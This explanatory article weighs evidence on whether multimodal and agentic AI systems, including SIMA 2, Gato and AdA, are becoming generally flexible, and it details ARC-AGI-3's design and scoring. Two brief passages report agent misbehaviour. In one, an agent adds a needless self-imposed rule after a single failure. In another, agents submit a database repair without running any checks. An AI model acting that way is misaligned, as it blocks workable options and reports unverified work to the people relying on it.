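# Whether multimodal and agentic AI systems are becoming generally flexible

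## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with the range and adaptability of human intelligence. The researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in a 2007 book of that title to contrast it with "narrow" AI, which works in a single domain such as chess. Bergmann and Downie (2024) review proposed definitions in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* and find no consensus on what would qualify.

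For decades, narrow AI was easy to recognise because each successful system did one thing. It is harder to recognise now that a single model can summarise a contract, describe a photograph and write a program, and, with suitable software around it, operate a computer or play a game. A model may have this range because its developers trained it on enough examples of each kind of task. Or it may have cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to handle a new kind of task by working out what it requires, without having been trained for it.

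Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress reflects greater flexibility. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving unfamiliar puzzles, argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that leading models' reasoning was still limited by how well their training had covered the domain. That judgement dates from January 2026 and is open to question again because of newer models.

### Multimodal models and agents

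A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. For example, one model reads a photograph and a typed question and answers in text, while another turns camera images into movements of a robot arm. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and they do not change in ordinary use. A model can handle several kinds of data without being flexible. Bergmann and Downie argue that a model can span language, vision and speech and still have only the skills that its training data contained.

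An agent is a model run in a loop. The model receives an observation and chooses an action, then software carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and action.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated laboratory that an agent explores by typing commands. The agent had to measure the temperature of a substance in the living room and then put the substance in one of several boxes, depending on the reading. An agent given records of earlier tasks looked around the living room, then the kitchen, picked up a thermometer, read −5°C on its ninth turn and put the substance in the correct box on its twelfth. An agent without such records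 went back to survey the living room four more times and ran out of turns.

The harness is the software around the model. It determines which tools and prompts the model gets and what the model remembers between steps, so two agents with identical weights can behave very differently.

### Two families of AGI definition

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence are based only on what a system can do, not on how it acquired its abilities. The best known is in the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such definitions have practical appeal because employers and governments care whether the work gets done.

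AGI has proved hard to define. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a contract clause under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so someone had to be able to tell when it had. According to press reports in 2024, the two companies had settled on systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In 2025 they assigned verification to an expert panel, and by Willison's reading the clause ended in April 2026. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published that same April, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it. Bergmann and Downie also relay an objection to defining AGI by economic value, taken from a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, that the economic value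 of some human abilities, such as emotional intelligence, is difficult to state.

Other definitions concern how a system acquires its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (what is built in before it meets the task), its experience (how much relevant information it receives about the task) and the difficulty of the generalization (how far the new situations differ from the old). By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less experience is more intelligent.

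Chollet brings in efficiency because developers can give a system skill by supplying enough data or hand-coded knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things, so chess skill is fair evidence of intelligence in people. The same skill in a chess program isn't, because its developers may have done the general thinking.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* uses this idea to define AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI slightly differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The paper is about a test of learning unknown games without instructions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence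 reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but grants that efficient acquisition is one manifestation of it. Chollet concedes that performance is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal.

The same system can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a company trains a model on a million worked examples from every existing occupation, and the model then does most paid work better than people do. It is AGI by OpenAI's Charter. But if a new occupation appears and the model needs another million examples to learn it, where an apprentice needs a few months, it fails Chollet's definition. Conversely, a system that learns any unfamiliar task as quickly as a person meets Chollet's definition, but it fails the Charter's if it cannot do most paid work until someone teaches it fields such as law and bookkeeping.

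In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize describes very small networks that resemble that second system. They do all their substantial task-specific training on the puzzle they are trying to solve. They score well for their size, but they are far less efficient than humans and would not be useful in a job.

### Four ways to learn a card game

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three places where a capability can be stored: the weights, an external memory, and the context, meaning the material in the model's current input. Because the weights can change before or during a task, a system can acquire a capability in four ways.

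In **retraining**, developers collect many examples of good play and adjust the model's weights until it reproduces that play. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, did this for eight games, including Uno, three forms of poker and the Chinese game DouDizhu. For most of the games, they had existing programs play and kept only the winners' moves. They used a million training examples for each of the three most complex games and 400,000 for each of the other five. In DouDizhu, the retrained models played nearly as well as the program that had generated their training examples.

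After retraining, the skill is in the weights, so the model can use it in every later conversation without a reminder. But the same weights also hold the model's other skills. When Wang and colleagues trained one model on all eight games, games with similar rules helped each other and dissimilar games interfered. The model also did worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, though mixing general training material back in limited the decline. Wang and colleagues regard retraining as the proper test of learning ability because, they argue, prompting only shows whether a model can apply what it already has. Chollet's argument suggests nearly the opposite, since skill that takes a million examples to acquire is weak evidence of learning ability when a person can learn Uno in an evening.

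**Test-time training** briefly updates a model's weights on the task it is attempting. The model might receive ten recorded hands of the new game, train on them for a few minutes and then play. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) traces the technique from early methods, which adapted a model to the test inputs, to later ones, which use the demonstrations supplied with a reasoning problem. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that these methods mostly train for one task, or for a set known in advance, and then reset the weights.

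With **in-context learning**, the model's weights stay fixed and the player explains the game in the prompt. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) describes a prompt that gives the model's role, a summary of the rules, the effects of the special cards, the last card played, the model's hand and the legal moves. If nobody had written down the game's rules, the prompt would have to include a record of the hands played so far, and the model would have to infer the rules from it. The model keeps the skill only while that text is in its context, and starts over in a new conversation without it.

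**External memory.** After each hand, the agent writes a note to a file, perhaps that holding back high cards tends to lose, and it reads the file before the next hand. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) lists the forms this memory can take, from raw records and summaries to libraries of executable skills. People can inspect the file, edit it and give it to another agent, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out, but if they delete it, the skill is lost. Mistakes also persist. In an experiment in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an agent combining ingredients to make gems failed once and then added a rule to its own instructions against many other combinations, one of which would have worked.

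Saved notes have no effect until the harness puts them into the model's input, so external memory works through in-context learning. The two differ in how long the material lasts. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared saved experience with lasting weight updates, using one small model on 109 tasks in four environments and scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. With no memory of earlier tasks, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Success rose to 37.0% with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights toward whatever earned reward, to 49.4% with records of past attempts in the context, and to 51.6% with both. However, agents that relied on the records often skipped checks that the new task needed, for instance submitting a database repair without running a single query. Results from one small model are weak evidence for a general ranking, and Mirtaheri and colleagues cite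 another comparison, on a different sort of task, in which weight updates did better.

Continual learning is a more demanding aim than any of these techniques. It means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what the system already had. When the learning changes the model's weights, the familiar obstacle is the decline that Wang and colleagues measured.

### Many skills, flexibility and novelty

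A model trained on a hundred card games has a hundred skills, but whether it is flexible depends on how well it plays games it wasn't trained on. Chollet made this point in criticizing the practice of testing AI on ever larger collections of tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can train for all of them, so adding more tasks only measures more skills. He uses "flexibility" only for the ability to handle a broad category of tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen.

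That last condition matters because a task can be new to the system but familiar to its developers. A fresh deal in DouDizhu is a hand the retrained model has never seen, but its developers knew it would face such hands. Chollet calls success of this kind system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization requires that neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before, as with a game invented after training ends.

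The common labels "held-out" and "zero-shot" are weaker than they sound. A held-out task is one that developers kept out of training to use as a test, and a zero-shot attempt is one made without examples of the task or training on it. Both labels fit a new deal in a card game even when thousands of web pages explain the game's strategy. Changing a game's name and description doesn't make it a new game either. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played noughts and crosses under other names and descriptions, did about as well as before, and frequently identified the game from its rules. This does not prove that they were repeating remembered moves. In one of the renamed versions, Gemini 3.1 FL named the game in only a quarter of its reasoning records and still played almost perfectly.

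Li and colleagues built *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games, to avoid this difficulty. The games have hidden rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent that relies on general knowledge of offices will do badly until it learns from the results of its actions.

### Five questions to ask of each case

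How far a success counts as evidence of flexibility depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What was new, and to whom? Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data of a commercial model, so the answer is often partial. A test written after the training and kept private gives the best assurance.

2. Where did the learning take place? A high score may reflect ability that the model brought along. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between the early rounds and the late ones, by 25.2 points against 23.0.

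3. What did people supply? They may have provided rules, demonstrations, a list of legal moves or an elaborate harness. With Claude Opus 5 as the model throughout, Li and colleagues recorded an average peak score of 53.4 in a harness that discarded everything between rounds and 74.5 in OpenCode, a general harness for programming work with file tools. A harness that someone has tailored to the test is more troubling, because part of the solution may then be the designer's.

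4. How do efficiency and reliability compare with those of humans? Efficiency can mean examples, attempts or action efficiency, which is how few actions a system needs to solve a new environment compared with people. A good deal turns on which people. The top human result in *Learn2Play Bench* was a peak of 84.3, against 80.1 for the best agent, and Li and colleagues report a human lead. The average for the top five humans was 75.1, which is below that agent.

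5. Did the learning carry over? Transfer is the use of something learned on one task to do better on a different one. Half of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* test a mild form of it by changing the characters, objects or layout from round to round while the rules stay the same. Even there agents could learn more slowly than in games that repeated exactly, and the loss tended to be larger for weaker models.

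## From Gato to SIMA 2, one agent across many virtual worlds

Games and simulations are convenient for testing flexibility because researchers can put an agent in a new world without building anything physical. Google DeepMind has tried several times to build a single agent for many such worlds. The most ambitious attempt is SIMA 2, which plays commercial video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Two older DeepMind systems, Gato and AdA, each had some of the abilities such an agent needs.

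### Gato and AdA

A program that plays Atari games and a program that moves a robot arm ordinarily have different inputs and outputs, so they need different networks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) used one network for both by converting everything into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. They split text into word fragments and gave each fragment a number. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and ordered them row by row. Button presses were already whole numbers. For a continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, they divided the range of values into 1,024 steps and used the number of the step.

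Gato, the resulting model, learned to predict the next text or action token from the tokens before it. In a game, the current image was added to the sequence, and Gato predicted the tokens of an action. The game then carried out that action, and the next image was added to the sequence.

Gato used a single set of about 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues scored the control tasks on a scale from 0% for random actions to 100% for expert performance, where the expert was usually a specialised program whose behaviour Gato had imitated. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of these tasks. That is a wide range of skills, but Gato had trained on recorded examples of each one.

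Reed and colleagues would have preferred to teach Gato new tasks by putting a demonstration in its context, but the context held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration. They retrained the weights instead. After retraining on 500 recorded demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those demonstrations almost never did, so Gato's earlier training had transferred. The earlier training gave no such advantage on the Atari game Boxing when it included no other Atari games.

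AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, could learn a new task without changing its weights. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained it by reinforcement learning on a vast supply of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). In a typical task, the agent had to reach a goal in a room of coloured objects without being told some of the rules for combining them. It had several tries, and the room was reset after each one. Because the agent kept its memory between tries, it could use the first to find out which two objects produced the one it needed, then go straight to them on the next. On tasks it hadn't trained on, it improved over a few tries about as quickly as human players.

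AdA's improvement within a task is in-context learning, which Gato's short context had largely ruled out. But all of AdA's tasks came from one generator, with the same kinds of rooms, objects and rules. The experiments showed that AdA had learned to explore that family of worlds, but gave no reason to think it could learn a commercial video game the same way.

### How SIMA 2 sees, acts and learned to play

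Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) as a shift from mastering single games to following instructions in many. It learned over 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the announcement of its successor. The first SIMA learned language only from the labels on its gameplay recordings, so it could fail on an instruction in unfamiliar words.

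*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on a Gemini model. The agent receives a stream of screen images and an instruction. It outputs text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or a reply to the user. The game gives it no hidden information, such as the coordinates of objects, so it uses much the same interface as a human player.

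People supplied most of the gameplay data. Some played freely and afterwards described what they had done. Others worked in pairs, where one person gave live instructions and the other played, so each instruction came before the action it caused. These recordings don't contain reasoning, so the SIMA Team had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit a smaller set of successful examples. The team mixed all this with Gemini's ordinary training material and used it to retrain Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes software could check.

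The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had put considerable work into the prompts. SIMA 2's ability to move and act in these games therefore came from the training.

SIMA 2 drew on Gemini's knowledge of language and the world. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin although all its gameplay instructions had been in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. These are cases of transfer, because the agent combined Gemini's knowledge with its gameplay training in ways that no gameplay recording had shown it.

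In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players, whether human raters or software judged the attempts. It was closest to humans at interacting with things and moving objects, and further behind in combat and gathering resources. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because human players had to meet the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds. They failed some tasks because they weren't paying attention at the start or because the testing system was delayed, and they did better when the SIMA Team removed the limits.

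### Games and worlds left out of training

Each of those tests began from a saved point absent from the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar. For a harder test, the SIMA Team left two games out of the gameplay training. One was *ASKA*, a survival game about building a Viking village, which had been on sale in an early version since June 2024. The other was *Minecraft*, where they ran 50 kinds of task from MineDojo, a research collection, each from 15 starting conditions.

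SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% (presumably percentage points) in each game. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed tasks in two. This doesn't mean SIMA 2 succeeded in 52% of its attempts, because an agent could complete a kind of task from one starting point and fail it from others.

*Minecraft* was new to SIMA 2's gameplay training, but the web is full of text and pictures about it, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to see whether Gemini's existing knowledge would help. *ASKA* is a better test in this respect, but it involves gathering wood, crafting tools and using menus, as several of the training games do. SIMA 2's developers had therefore prepared it for survival games, though they could not have prepared it for the details of *ASKA*.

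The SIMA Team also recruited people who had played video games but not *Minecraft* or *ASKA*, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of 16 *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of 25 sampled *ASKA* tasks. The team suggests that its agent is approaching the performance of a person new to such a game, but cautions against reading much into the comparison. Humans more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

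A bigger problem with this comparison is that the human baseline leaves out most of what makes people good at new games. The SIMA Team had to use first attempts because people stopped being novices within two or three tasks, having learned the mechanics and the layout of the world. The SIMA Team report no similar improvement from SIMA 2 over its first few tasks. Its gains in *ASKA* came from further training.

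Two other tests were less like the training games, but they produced no success rates. One used *The Gunk*, a story-driven game in which the player cleans a planet with a handheld suction device, a tool none of the training games had. With a person giving instructions along the way, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and concluded that it should hold down the mouse button. This is a small example of working out what an unfamiliar task requires, though the person was deciding what to do next.

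The other test used Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world frame by frame from a text description or an image. Its worlds are useful for testing because a newly generated scene cannot have been in an agent's training data. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, yet it found its way to named places in photorealistic towns and landscapes. Google DeepMind called this "an unprecedented level of adaptability", which is a strong claim to base on a set of demonstrations. Walking to a named object was a familiar task, even in new places. Genie 3 could not have supported much more than that, since its worlds stay coherent for only about a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*.

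### The self-improvement loop

SIMA 2 can also get better at a new game without human demonstrations of it. The SIMA Team set up a loop with four steps:

1. **Proposing a task.** A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. **Attempting it.** SIMA 2 plays, and the system records the attempt as a video.
3. **Scoring the attempt.** Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
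4. **Further training.** The scored attempts become training data, and the retrained agent begins the next round.

To test this, the SIMA Team first replaced the proposed tasks with a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. The original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, the agent scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played *ASKA* for at least several hours.

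That last result needs some caution because the SIMA Team used the same kind of Gemini scoring to train the agent and to compare it with the humans. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning what Gemini scores highly. The team had tuned the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. The agent had also practised the same tasks it was tested on.

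The full loop, with Gemini proposing tasks, gave evidence that depends less on the scorer. SIMA 2 struggled at first with the crafting menu in *ASKA*, which differs from those in the training games. Gemini used the scores to find the agent's weak skills and focus on them, and the agent eventually learned to craft. When a person then gave it instructions through the early part of the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

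The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to test whether the practice carried over to new settings. The team had the agent practise in generated urban scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it in natural landscapes, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. It improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and beat the original agent on most of the landscape tasks. This is the project's best evidence of transfer, but the transfer is mostly from one kind of navigation to another, and Gemini again did the scoring.

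Google DeepMind describes the loop as working "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". The claim about demonstrations is fair, but people wrote the fixed list of tasks, tuned the scoring instructions and told the task-setting model to focus on skills that would advance the game.

SIMA 2 also does not learn as it plays. The fourth step retrains its weights on the agent's own scored attempts instead of expert games, so only the next version of the agent is better. AdA, by contrast, improved from one try to the next with fixed weights, although only in its own family of worlds. Other agents rely on external memory. Voyager, for example, stored working *Minecraft* programs in a skill library. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop similar to SIMA 2's, except that a model turns the scored attempts into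 written skills and warnings for the next attempt.

The SIMA Team does not report how much practice SIMA 2 needed to reach the shelter in *ASKA*, so readers cannot judge how efficiently the agent learns.

They also don't report whether the agent still played the other games as well after practising *ASKA*. That matters because the original gameplay training had already weakened some of the general ability SIMA 2 got from Gemini. Compared with the ordinary Flash-Lite model, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression and point out that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to converse. A loss of nearly a fifth on the science questions still seems more than minor, and a system that kept learning new games would have to avoid further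 losses like it.

### Limits and later work

The SIMA Team say that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached the goal. Its memory is short because a long context would slow its reactions. It also still has trouble controlling the keyboard and mouse precisely and understanding complicated 3D scenes.

Gemini Pro could partly make up for SIMA 2's short memory by watching the game, keeping a written summary and sending SIMA 2 instructions. Together, they handled a user's request at the start to do the opposite of every later instruction. SIMA 2 alone generally acts on the immediate instruction and not on earlier ones.

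Google DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a preview for a small group of academics and game developers, and no independent test of it appears to have been published. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called it an interesting result in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said that earlier attempts to train one system for several games had not succeeded and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". An outside test could also avoid relying on Gemini's scores. *GTAGym* (2026), for example, describes tasks based on missions in *Grand Theft Auto* and checks success against the game's internal state.

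SIMA 3 does not seem to have appeared by the end of October 2026, but Google DeepMind released Genie 4 that month. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that its worlds stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's. *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, a French news report, describes a general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting inside these worlds by breaking goals into steps and checking the results. Two minutes is still short for testing the long tasks that SIMA 2 did poorly on.

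Other groups have found transfer between games, usually with further training or between closely related games. In *Odysseus* (2026), researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on five levels of *Super Mario Land* and found signs of generalization to five unseen levels and to another Mario game. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *GameWorld* (2026) reports that Lumine, an agent from ByteDance, transfers to other open-world games with additional training for each one. But agents often make progress toward a goal without reaching it, even when the game pauses while the model computes its next move, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

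Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) took a different approach in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They put four general-purpose coding agents into a new *Minecraft* world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had no gameplay training like SIMA 2's and no instructions on strategy. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, divided the work among themselves and shared notes, and they killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, but the four agents' combined playing time was about 109 hours.

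The agents learned during the run even though their weights were fixed. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a fault in the crafting function, and a fix for it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four. They had more trouble with the dragon, which killed them 69 times. It took about 21 hours for one agent to point out that crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Many *Minecraft* players know this before they meet the dragon, and the model had probably read it many times in training, but that did not ensure the agents would use the knowledge when they needed it.

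This does not mean that general models have overtaken SIMA 2 at its own task, because the coding agents never looked at the screen. A software library gave them an exact list of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and another component planned their routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from images with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also report only one run, on the Easy setting, in which the characters died 605 times. Because the model already had extensive knowledge of *Minecraft*, they do not claim that the run tests whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

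## ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unknown games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI models can learn unfamiliar games. It made 135 games for the test so that they would be new to the models. Players get no instructions and have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. At least two untrained people managed this in every game, while the best AI model at launch scored 0.5%. Newer models have scored far higher.

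### How the earlier ARC tests lost their novelty

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize kept the puzzles it used for official scores private, so remembered answers were of little use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best models had still reached 96% on the first test and 84.6% on the second, compared with human averages of about 77% and 60%.

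*ARC Prize 2025* argued that these scores had become hard to interpret because the private puzzles were too similar to the public ones. A model trained on enough public puzzles was also prepared for the private ones, even though it had never seen them. The evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's software gives a model each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor any colours, but Gemini still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. It is hard to see how Gemini could have known this without seeing a good deal of ARC material in training. ARC Prize could not tell whether such preparation was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

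### The games

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no on-screen explanation of the actions or how the game works. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible actions as four directional moves, a click on a chosen cell, undo and reset. Some games use only the click. In the game code-named tu93, the player has to cross a maze while disarming turrets. In g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, so the player has to plan that path to make the ghost hold a switch open later.

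The games contain no words and require no knowledge of the world beyond what ARC Prize calls core knowledge. This includes basic geometry, simple counting and a grasp of what objects are, which children acquire before about age four. The games are also turn-based. Quick reactions and precise mouse control, which gave SIMA 2 trouble, make no difference.

Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each and 183 in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a harness for the test. Later levels combine and extend what earlier ones introduced. In g50t, for instance, the player eventually has to coordinate several ghosts. Each game therefore includes a small test of transfer, and a player who gets through the first level without understanding it will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

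In the official test at launch, ARC Prize gave the model a short prompt explaining that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to reply. The model had no tools. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn in context. Each turn included what the model had written in its previous reply, so it could keep notes.

ARC Prize hired eleven game developers to make the games, its president, Greg Kamradt, told the newsletter Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Each game began as a half-page description for the team to criticise, and human testers tried it once there was a playable version. ARC Prize also had software press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that it fail to beat any level after the introductory ones.

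The 135 games are divided into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play.
- 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The models run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games leak.
- 55 private games for the prize competition. Entrants submit their code, and ARC Prize runs it on its own servers.

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC Prize gave ARC-AGI-3 more private games than public ones so that there would be less to train on, and it gave the private games different and harder mechanics. Lukas Donkers, the first developer it hired, told Push to Talk that training on the public games would probably not help with the private ones because they have too little in common. ARC Prize keeps results on the public games off its official leaderboard. It released a program that scores 100% on the public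 games by replaying human moves, to show how little such results can mean.

### What "100%" means for humans

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how members of the public tested the games in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Each person received about $130 for taking part and $5 for every game completed. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI models, and nobody told them the games had anything to do with AI. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them independently completed all its levels.

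ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them. ARC Prize published records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are meant to be the easier ones, and only 145 attempts (42%) ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did.

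The time limit explains few of the failures. ARC Prize asked people to finish up after 20 minutes, but half of the unsuccessful attempts across the whole study lasted less than six minutes. Many people seem to have given up, which is understandable because they might have earned $5 sooner by switching to another game.

Claims about ARC-AGI-2 had the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that "100%" meant that at least two people had solved each task at least in part. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the semi-private tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the LessWrong user momom2 made a rough estimate from ARC Prize's graphs, with help from Claude, that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. That is still far above the launch models' scores, but a model could outscore the average tester with well under 100%.

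### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores agents by how efficiently they use actions compared with people playing the game for the first time. It calls this measure relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rest of the calculation. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

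level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The score for the whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

game score = (1 × score on level 1 + 2 × score on level 2 + …) ÷ (1 + 2 + …)

The early levels count for less because they are easy and a player may get through them by luck. A game's score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

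Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baselines for the first three are 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent completes those three in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | – | not completed | 0 | 0 |
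| 5 | 5 | – | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25 ÷ 15, or 15%. This is below the cap of (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%, so the cap has no effect. If the agent had been much faster than the baseline and scored the maximum of 1.15 on all three levels, the average would be 46%, and the cap would reduce it to 40%.

This is the April 2026 version of the rule. Coverage of the launch, such as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, describes an older version, in which the baseline was the second-best of ten players and no level could score more than 1.0. ARC Prize gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice made the lowest action counts impossible, so the old baseline depended on luck. The old maximum also penalized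 players who beat the baseline on every level but one, because their faster levels could not make up for the slow one.

### Whether the scoring explains the low scores

After the revision, the launch scores on the semi-private games were 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

momom2 accused ARC Prize of having chosen a metric that guarantees high scores for humans and punishes anything below human level. By this account, squaring serves no purpose, and together with the extra weight on late levels it makes the score informative only for systems that are already close to human performance. The baselines are also noisy. In bp35, for example, only two people completed the final level, so the baseline there is simply the slower of the two.

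ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage brute force. Without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize thought would make near-human play hard to distinguish from wasteful play. Brute force had already done well in a 2025 preview competition, where the two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, far above any of the language models at launch.

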